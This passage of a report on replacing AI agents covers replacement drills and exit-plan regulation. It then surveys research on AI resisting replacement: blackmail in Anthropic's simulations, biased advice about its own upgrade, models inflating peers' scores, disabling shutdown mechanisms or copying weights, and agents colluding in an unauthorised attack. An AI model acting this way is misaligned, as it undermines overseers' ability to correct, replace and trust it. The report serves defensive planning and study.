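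**Switch.** At 10:00 the drill leader revokes the key, with 12 cases open. An alert reaches the engineer on duty at 10:06. She spends 21 minutes looking for a manager who can approve the switch to the successor, and five more changing the settings. Staff then check the successor's first decisions until 10:52, when they let it make payments. About 43 new requests arrive in the meantime.

**Measurements.**

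| Measure | How the team counts it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to recover | From the loss of the model until the successor works to an accepted standard | 52 minutes |
| Quality lost | Incumbent's share of correct decisions minus the successor's | 6 points (96% to 90%) |
| Tasks stranded | Open cases that the successor could not finish | 3 of 12 |
| Human hours | All staff time, including preparation and checking | 24 hours |

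To measure quality, staff mark 100 of the successor's decisions and 100 of the incumbent's from the previous Tuesday, without knowing which model made which. The successor scores six points lower, but the 95% interval for that loss runs from about −1 to 13 points, so one drill can't establish that the successor is worse. Four drills with the same results would narrow the interval to 2.5 to 9.5 points.

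Preparation took eight of the 24 hours, checking took ten, and the switch and the stranded cases took six. Only those six hours indicate how much work a real emergency would cause. At $800 a day, the drill costs $2,400, or $9,600 a year if the company runs it every quarter.

**Return.** At 14:00 the team restores the key and sends new requests to the incumbent, while the successor finishes its open cases. The incumbent receives a summary of what the successor did. The team should not restore the frozen copy to the live system, because that would erase four hours of refund records.

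To fix the problems the drill exposed, the company names a second person who can approve a switch and gives the engineer on duty authority to act alone at night. In all three stranded cases, the agent had promised the customer something and recorded the promise only in a conversation on the provider's servers, so the team adds a field for promises to its own case records. The team also turns the successor's ten mistakes into regression tests, then repeats the part of the drill that failed to check that the repairs work.

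### A drill with no AI at all

To test general dependence, a company has to turn off every model for a few hours, including the assistants that staff might use to look up the refund rules. In the example, four employees who each handle six requests an hour would process 48 of the 100 that arrive in two hours. The rest would wait in a queue or go through a simple web form.

The drill leader should record the number of cases handled and every question that nobody could answer, such as why the agent refunds one type of delivery fee but not another. In a drill for a coding agent, an engineer could try, without help, to fix a small fault in a part of the program that only the agent has changed.

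Few teams seem to have practised replacing a model. *The Model API Is Tier 0 Now* (2026), an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, says that teams have a rehearsed plan for losing a database but usually shrug when asked about losing the model. The post cites no survey to support this.

### What fault injection has shown

Engineers used fault injection, the practice of causing failures on purpose, long before language models existed. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program shuts down servers at random during working hours, when engineers are around to respond. Netflix also runs Chaos Kong exercises, which simulate the loss of a whole Amazon cloud region. Since 2006, Google has run disaster exercises that test people and procedures as well as machines. In one scenario, an earthquake cut off its California headquarters, and offices elsewhere had to manage without it.

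The best-known evidence comes from September 2015, when Amazon's cloud had a serious failure in one region. Netflix reported only a brief disruption and credited its exercises. That is the company's own account, and Netflix also had spare capacity in other regions, so it is unclear how much the exercises helped.

The method only partly applies to AI models. Netflix can replace a server with another that runs the same software, so its engineers mainly need to check that the service is back. A backup model may restore the service but give worse answers.

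No organisation appears to have published results from a drill in which it withdrew a long-running agent's model and had another model take over the agent's memory and open tasks. The nearest published case is much smaller. Nguyen's *Fault-injecting our LLM provider to trust Bifrost fallbacks* describes a 45-minute exercise at Buildkite, which makes software for testing and releasing code. The exercise involved a service that reads the log of a failed test run and writes a one-paragraph summary. The service's fallback, reached through the Bifrost gateway, was Claude Haiku 4.5.

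Nguyen simulated three kinds of trouble at OpenAI:

- When every request met a rate limit, the gateway tried a second OpenAI key and then moved to Haiku, as intended.
- When half the requests returned server errors, the gateway retried OpenAI too many times. The slowest 5% of summaries took about 18 seconds or more, until Nguyen reduced the number of retries.
- When OpenAI took 30 seconds to answer but returned no error, the fallback never started. Nguyen added a time limit, after which the switch happened in four seconds.

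After these repairs, no summary failed in any of the three scenarios. The exercise also exposed a prompt written for OpenAI's formatting. Nguyen's post promotes Bifrost, and nobody has independently confirmed the results. It reports response times and failures but not whether Haiku's summaries were correct, and a service that writes one paragraph at a time has almost no state to lose. The exercise is still useful evidence that a fallback can seem ready and fail for ordinary reasons.

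A drill can also reveal a dependence that nobody meant to test. In another exercise, described in *Game day on our build cluster*, Nguyen shut off one of three groups of Amazon data centres to see how this would affect a program that sorts test failures. The program stopped working because it could reach only one OpenAI address.

GitLab has published a procedure for changing its default model but no drill results. The change normally takes 30 to 60 minutes because engineers have to release a new version of the software. GitLab's *AI Gateway* describes a shortcut that takes about two to five minutes, in which an engineer edits a protected setting and reruns the latest release. Someone who lacks access to that setting has to ask the IT department for it, which could delay the change during an outage. The instructions also warn that rerunning an older release by mistake could undo security fixes.

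The procedure's main example moves Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Google's cloud to Amazon's. This would help if Google's cloud failed but not if the model were withdrawn. For code generation, GitLab has a single chat command that changes both the model and the provider.

### Rules on tested exit plans

Banks and insurers in Europe already have to plan for the loss of an important supplier. Article 28 of the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires an exit plan for each technology service that supports a "critical or important" function. Such services probably include fraud detection but not writing assistants. The plans must be "sufficiently tested and reviewed periodically", and a firm must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business, breaking its regulatory duties or giving clients a worse service.

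The Act doesn't define what counts as sufficient, and the requirement varies with the firm's size and risk. A meeting in which managers talk through a plan might satisfy a supervisor, but it would not have revealed the expired key or the missing manager in the earlier examples.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, gives more detailed guidance in its supervisory statement SS2/21, *Outsourcing and third party risk management*. The statement distinguishes a planned exit from a "stressed" one, such as one caused by a supplier's sudden insolvency. The PRA expects firms to test stressed exits as far as possible, decide who can activate the exit plan, and define success by cost, functionality and time. These measures are close to those in the refund drill. The PRA also expects firms to manage the risks that the test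 itself creates, such as data theft.

A stressed exit can involve losing more than a model. IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?* describes a chatbot that Los Angeles schools introduced in March 2024. By July its maker, AllHere Education, had furloughed most of its staff and the chatbot was offline. A second model would not have kept the chatbot running, because the company responsible for the rest of the software had collapsed.

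Contracts offer limited protection. DORA requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period, during which the supplier keeps the service going while the customer moves. That would help with a retirement or a commercial dispute, but it could not have kept Fable 5 available against a government order. In *Building Resilience In The Age Of Export-Controlled AI*, the lawyers Viswanathan and Wadehra note that model providers' contracts typically make an exception for such orders. They also apply Indian banking rules to the June suspension. Those rules tell banks to consider bringing a lost service in-house, which they think is unrealistic because banks lack the hardware and have no rights to the model. An open-weight model would solve the rights problem, but banks would still lack the hardware.

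Regulators have so far applied these general rules to AI without writing a specific test for replacing a model:

- The ECB (2025) published a guide to cloud outsourcing in July 2025. According to CMS's *ECB issues new guidance on outsourcing cloud services*, exit plans should list milestones, tasks and skills, and estimate the time and cost. The guide concerns cloud services, but many banks reach their models through one.
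- The EU's financial regulators named 19 technology companies as critical suppliers in 2025, which puts them under direct supervision. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* notes that the list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft but no company that sells only AI. Officials expect to add one, without giving a date.
- In July 2026 the same regulators issued a statement on frontier models, the European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026). It begins with the danger that such models will help attackers find and exploit weaknesses. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*, concludes that the statement places no new duties on AI providers, although banks must still write DORA's existing requirements into their contracts.
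- In Britain, the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that most of the firms it consulted saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. The general outsourcing rules therefore still do most of the work.
- US guidance from April 2026 on how banks manage models leaves out generative and agentic AI, according to Tech Times' *Bank AI Oversight Expands to Every Exam* (2026). Examiners nevertheless press banks about kill switches and their dependence on vendors.

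A European bank that relies on a model for a critical function already has a legal reason to run a replacement drill. There is little public evidence of how well these drills work, since no regulator appears to have published results from a bank that practised leaving an AI provider.

### What a drill can miss

A short drill will miss most rare tasks. If an unusual kind of refund comes up twice in 20 working days, a half-day drill has about a 5% chance of including one, and four such drills have about an 18% chance. The team can add old examples to the queue under test accounts, but only for problems it already knows about.

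The fallback can also break between drills. As ryanmcdonaldus, in *LLM failover is not cloud failover*, points out, models, prompts and tools keep changing, so a backup that nobody uses will stop working. Suppose a fallback breaks once a year on average, at random, and stays broken until the next drill finds and repairs the fault. If *T* is the time between drills in years, the share of time it spends broken is

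*1 − (1 − e^(−T)) / T*

With one drill a year, the fallback would be broken 37% of the time. Quarterly drills, which the gateway vendor Tetrate recommends, would reduce this to about 12%. A weekly automatic test would reduce it to 1% if it could find the same faults. Such a test can detect an expired key or a changed format, but not that a manager has left the company. Most teams should probably combine frequent automatic tests with a few full drills.

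Drills also tend to happen under good conditions, when staff are at their desks and the fallback's provider is not dealing with a rush of customers from a failed rival. Fable 5, however, disappeared on a Friday night. A company can hold some drills outside office hours, but it can't reproduce that rush of customers.

A successor may also do well for an afternoon because it is using the incumbent's notes and half-finished solutions. After a month it will rely more on its own notes and, in a codebase, on its own earlier changes. To test for this, a company could give the successor a tenth of its customers for a month, with separate memory, and compare the error rates each week. If the successor were six points less accurate, as in the example, overall accuracy would fall by 0.6 points for that month. Even the results of a month-long trial could mislead if an agent behaves differently in a drill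 than it would if the organisation were removing its model for good.

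## Do these safeguards hold if the agent resists replacement?

Backup models, test suites and drills all rest on the assumption that an agent does nothing to influence its own replacement. An agent resists replacement if it acts in ways that make its removal harder or less likely, whether or not it is conscious or has wishes. Researchers have produced such behaviour many times in simulations, but no one knows how often it occurs in ordinary work.

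### Accidental and strategic entrenchment

An agent is entrenched when removing it would harm the organisation too much. This can happen by accident. For example, a refund agent might handle thousands of cases without anyone writing down how it treats unusual ones, and after a year no person or other model can do the work as well.

Entrenchment is strategic if the agent builds up or withholds state because doing so keeps it from being replaced. The same refund agent might leave unusual cases out of its notes so that a successor would do badly.

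An agent's handover notes could have the same gaps whether it withheld facts to resist replacement or just took poor notes. The models in Goyal and Ray's experiment left facts out of their notes although nothing in the task gave them a reason to, so a gap is poor evidence of strategy. A team could learn more by asking the agent for two sets of notes on the same work, one for its own later use and one for a different model that will replace it. If the second set regularly lacked facts that the first contained, poor note-taking would not explain the difference. None of the main experiments below makes this comparison, so strategic withholding is still only a hypothesis.

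Entrenchment could also spread without any agent trying to avoid replacement. Organisations tend to keep agents that are expensive to replace, so badly documented agents may stay in use longer than well-documented ones. Nobody seems to have tested this either.

### Pressure to delegate

Competition between firms may make both kinds of entrenchment more likely. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that as AI systems get better at business decisions, firms that insist on strict human oversight will lose ground to firms that give it up. They also expect firms to stop investing in human skills for tasks that AI can't yet do but may soon take over. They are writing about society's dependence on AI in general, and they stress that it could grow without any deliberate scheme by AI systems.

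The argument can also apply to dependence on one model. Documentation, tests and drills take time and bring in no revenue, so a firm under pressure may cut them first, leaving more of its agent's knowledge unrecorded. An agent with wider authority and fewer people checking its work would also have more chances to withhold knowledge.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse. In Jedlička's view, people will notice what is happening, interpret it and fight over it, and their reactions could slow or reverse the trend. He also lists personal attachment among the forces that will shape the use of AI. Attachment could instead increase dependence, because staff who like an agent may defend it against replacement.

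Neither paper measures how much firms delegate. The corrective reactions that Jedlička expects do exist. European banks must test their exit plans, and some security chiefs responded to the June suspension by recommending systems that let firms switch models. These reactions have not yet solved the problem, as most executives in IBM's survey still expected a switch to be difficult.

### Tests in which a model learns that it will be replaced

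The best-known experiment on replacement is Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, from June 2025. Sixteen models from several companies each played an email agent at a fictional firm, where it could read all the firm's email and send messages without approval. The agent read that an executive planned to replace it later that day and that he was having an affair. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times per model and counted how often the agent tried to blackmail him.

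In one version, the agent had instructions to serve American interests, and its replacement would pursue opposite goals. In another, the agent had no assigned goal, and the replacement had the same priorities but performed better. The table gives blackmail rates for some of the models.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
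| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | about 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone in tests with neither a threat of replacement nor conflicting goals. Conflicting goals seem to explain nearly all of GPT-4.1's blackmail, while for Opus 4 the threat of replacement was almost enough on its own to lead to blackmail.

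Anthropic largely accepts the objection that the scenario was contrived. Its researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. They also closed off honest alternatives, for instance by making the other managers unreachable. The rates therefore measure how often these models misbehaved under these conditions, and can't be used to estimate how often an agent in a real company would. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use when it published the results.

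The wording of the prompts may matter too. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind research published in March 2026 found that earlier results of this kind came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving a goal. Without such language, scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing in that research. This doesn't fully explain Anthropic's results, because many of its models resorted to blackmail even with no assigned goal. The two teams may have reached different results because they used different models or scenarios.

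In *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests on five agents, giving an agent a long-term goal increased scheming more than any other factor, but some scheming remained when the researchers switched off every factor they had varied. An organisation might therefore lower the risk by giving its agents limited tasks instead of long-term goals, but it shouldn't expect to eliminate it.

Models may also behave differently when they identify a situation as a test. In 500 runs, Anthropic prompted Opus 4 to assess whether the scenario was real before acting. Of the roughly 107 runs in which the model's output described the scenario as real, 55.1% included blackmail, compared with 6.5% of the roughly 324 in which it described the scenario as an evaluation. This is weak evidence, because a model's statements may not reflect what determines its behaviour, but it suggests that a drill could make an agent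 look safer than it is.

A model's statements about its own replacement are a poor guide to whether it will resist. *Existential Indifference* (2026) collected responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and found no distress or self-preserving language about its expected retirement. That is somewhat reassuring, but Kang and colleagues found that models which all promised to follow the rules still broke them at different rates.

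### When the incumbent advises on its replacement

When an agent resists replacement, biased advice is probably a more common danger than blackmail. A manager may well ask an agent whether switching to a newer model is worth the trouble. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's answer depends on whether it is the one being replaced or the proposed replacement.

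They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a candidate model scored slightly higher than the deployed one, by up to five percentage points on average. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the deployed system and once as the candidate. The test scores were the same both times, so a consistent judge would give the same recommendation. The self-preservation rate is

*scenarios in which it recommends keeping the old model when deployed, but switching when it is the candidate / all scenarios*

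A model that always advises against small upgrades scores zero, because its advice doesn't depend on its role. Of the 23 models, 13 had rates above 40%. GPT-5.2 reached 61.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate at 3.5%. When cast as the deployed system, models with high rates often cited switching costs and operational risks that weren't in the scenario, but they dismissed the same costs as negligible when cast as the candidate.

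Some caution about small upgrades is reasonable. When the researchers asked the models to judge the same scenarios as outsiders, the models also often preferred to keep the old system if the new one was only slightly better. But the models with the highest rates also had the largest differences between their advice as the deployed system and their advice as outsiders, so caution can't explain the whole effect.

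The models may just have been arguing for whichever role the prompt gave them, and Migliarini and colleagues say that their measure doesn't reveal motives. The risk is the same either way, since a real incumbent also has a role, and a manager who follows its advice could keep an inferior model. The bias persisted even when the scenario described the deployed model as a security risk. In that version, three of the six models had higher rates of bias than on the ordinary test, and three had lower rates.

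Instructions helped but weren't reliable. Explicitly telling one Qwen model to accept replacement lowered its rate from 76.6% to 32.1%, and the same instruction lowered its reasoning version's rate from 33.2% to 3.2%. More reasoning also lowered GPT-OSS 20B's rate, from 69.8% at its low reasoning setting to 37.9% at its high one.

In another test, the researchers told each model its real name and gave it published benchmark results for itself and a rival. Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed its own successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials. It endorsed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 had better benchmark results than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a preference would most harm an organisation that wants a backup from a different provider.

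Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem and accepted nearly any replacement, including an OpenAI model that scored lower on a test of graduate-level science. An agent that always agrees to be replaced is easier to control, but its advice on whether to switch is no more useful than that of an agent that never agrees.

An incumbent's arguments can also be hard to tell from good advice. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models deliberately trained to oppose their own replacement. The models cited accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished work, which an organisation does stand to lose by switching. In one test, a model playing a university help-desk assistant argued clearly for being kept on during an account migration, but it did not refuse to cooperate and did not deceive anyone. Because a manager can't judge such an argument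 by how reasonable it sounds, the measured results of a drill are a better guide to what the organisation would lose.

### Models that protect or shape other models

An organisation that doesn't trust the incumbent's advice might ask a second model to review its work. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* casts doubt on that solution. Researchers at two University of California campuses had models grade another model's work or manage the server that held its weights, where doing the job honestly would have led to the other model's shutdown. The models were never told to protect it, but all eight models tested acted to do so in some trials, for example by inflating its scores, changing shutdown settings or copying its weights.

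The rates depended on the model and on its history with the other model. The behaviour was weaker, but still present, when the two had worked together badly. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly and argue that shutting down the other model would be wrong. A refusal is easier to deal with than an inflated score, because the team learns that it needs another reviewer.

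The prompts didn't stress the importance of a goal, so Google DeepMind's objection to the earlier experiments applies less here. But the company in the scenarios was still fictional, and the researchers don't know what causes the behaviour. Some of the behaviour, such as copying weights, would be impossible for most customers' agents, because a company that uses a model through an API doesn't have its weights. Inflated scores are a more realistic concern, because many companies already use one model to grade another.

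Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism more often when another model was present, in 31% of trials compared with 1% when it was alone. Testing an agent alone may therefore miss behaviour that appears when it works beside its backup.

An incumbent could also influence its successor directly, for example if a team asks it to write the fallback's prompt or choose the examples for fine-tuning. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) gave models influence over how their successors were built. The base models left the successor under the operator's control in 96% of cases. Models with a self-conception that could extend to a successor made it a continuation of themselves about half the time, against the operator's instruction. These were experimental scenarios, but a team can easily guard against this by having a person or an unrelated model write the prompt and choose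 the examples.

### Copies that act together

A company usually runs more than one copy of a model. It might have 50 agents that all use the same one. An incident at OpenAI shows that copies can act together even when their operator intends to keep them apart.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what Greenblatt and other investigators found for METR, which evaluates AI models. Between 7 and 13 July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate computing environments used an unauthorised message board. *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face* cites METR's figures of more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation* attributes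 95% of the activity to a single model.

The agents were trying to score well on a cybersecurity test, so the incident is not evidence that they would cooperate to avoid replacement. About 500 of them did not join the attack, and one decided that the activity was malicious and that it should stay away.

The incident still matters for planning a replacement. A second copy of the incumbent cannot independently check the first copy's notes. During a gradual switch, copies of the incumbent may also work beside the successor for weeks, often with access to the same files. If the organisation is removing the model for misconduct, withdrawing all the copies at once is safer.

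### The assumption behind each safeguard

A gateway makes switching quick only if the agent can't change the routing settings or use the keys. A coding agent may be able to change the settings if they are among the files it maintains.

Saved state is useful to a successor only if the successor can understand it. An agent that resisted replacement could leave programs or files that others find hard to follow. Hurried work can have the same result, so the organisation should insist on readable work whether or not it suspects resistance.

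Handover notes have to be accurate as well as readable. In a form like KC and Budathoki's, a dishonest agent could distort only the fields it fills in itself. But those fields include its doubts and its advice on what to do next, which software can't supply.

A fallback model has to be independent of the incumbent. It is not independent if the incumbent writes the fallback's instructions, or if the fallback protects the incumbent when asked to review it.

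An incumbent agent could bias the regression suite used to test its replacement. Teams often build these suites from the incumbent's past work and may ask it to write more cases, so it could favour cases it handles well. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a classification of possible risks, includes models that sabotage a successor's deployment or make the successor look inferior. To guard against this, people should choose some of the cases from the organisation's own records and keep them where the agent can't read or change them.

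A four-hour drill is a reliable test of permanent removal only if the agent behaves the same way in both. An agent with access to staff email or calendars may be able to tell a drill from a real removal.

The evidence for these weaknesses is uneven:

| Safeguard | Assumption | What researchers have tested | What is only argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The agent can't change the settings | Models changed shutdown settings in simulations | An agent would change a company's router |
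| Saved state | A successor can understand it | Agents' code can be harder to build on, without any intent | An agent would make its work obscure on purpose |
| Handover notes | The notes are accurate | Models leave out facts by accident | An agent would leave them out to keep its place |
| Fallback model | It is independent of the incumbent | Models shaped successors and protected other models in simulations | The same would happen in a company |
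| Regression suite | The incumbent can't influence it | Models inflated other models' scores in simulations | An incumbent would choose cases that favour it |
| Drill | The agent behaves as it would in a real removal | One model misbehaved less when it called a scenario a test | An agent would behave well until its final removal |

### Records, checks and the authority to switch

The first remedy is to have the gateway or harness copy every request, tool call and result to storage that the agent's account can't change or delete. This also helps against accidental entrenchment, because a successor can sometimes use the full history to repair poor notes.

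Such a record preserves what the agent did and wrote, including any misleading explanations, but it can't supply facts that the agent never mentioned. If the provider hides the model's reasoning, the customer will often have to infer why the agent acted. This may matter, because in *SchemeArena*, monitoring only an agent's actions sometimes increased scheming in closed models. Visible reasoning isn't a complete safeguard, since some agents schemed without showing it in their reasoning.

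The second remedy is to have someone else compare the notes with the record. Random checks are good at finding frequent mistakes. If 5% of an agent's 1,000 notes leave out something important, a reviewer who checks 50 at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one:

*1 − 0.95^50 = 0.92*

Random checks are much worse at finding a single important omission than at finding widespread ones. If only one of 1,000 notes is misleading, a random check of 50 has a 5% chance of including it. An agent that withheld knowledge strategically would need to leave out only the few facts that mattered most. Reviewers should therefore start with the cases in which a mistake would do the most harm, and take them from a source such as the payment system instead of the agent's own list.

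A model can do some of this checking. The peer-preservation results suggest that it should come from another provider, have never worked with the incumbent, and not be told that a poor review could lead to the incumbent's removal. Nobody appears to have shown that these precautions are enough, so people should check a share of the reviews themselves.

The third remedy is for people to keep the authority to replace the agent. They should control the keys, the routing settings and the final decision, and they should give the incumbent's opinion no special weight. If a provider hosts the model, revoking the key will normally stop the agent at its next call. A resisting agent would then have most of its influence before the switch, through its notes, its advice and any access it already had. If the organisation hosts the model itself, it also has to prevent the agent from accessing the weights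 and the servers that run them.

Limits on access are more reliable than instructions. When Anthropic told Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, still far too high. The agent could attempt blackmail only because it was allowed to read private email and send messages without approval, and a refund agent needs neither permission.

People with the authority to replace an agent may still decide not to use it. Suppose a company suspects its agent of misconduct, but a switch would stop work worth $20,000 a day for ten days. A manager who compares a certain loss of $200,000 with an unproven suspicion may well keep the agent, even if the agent has done nothing to influence the decision. A tested standby that could take over in one day would cut the loss to $20,000 and make it much easier to act on the suspicion. The company should also decide in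 advance what kinds of misconduct require a switch, before anyone has to weigh them against lost work.
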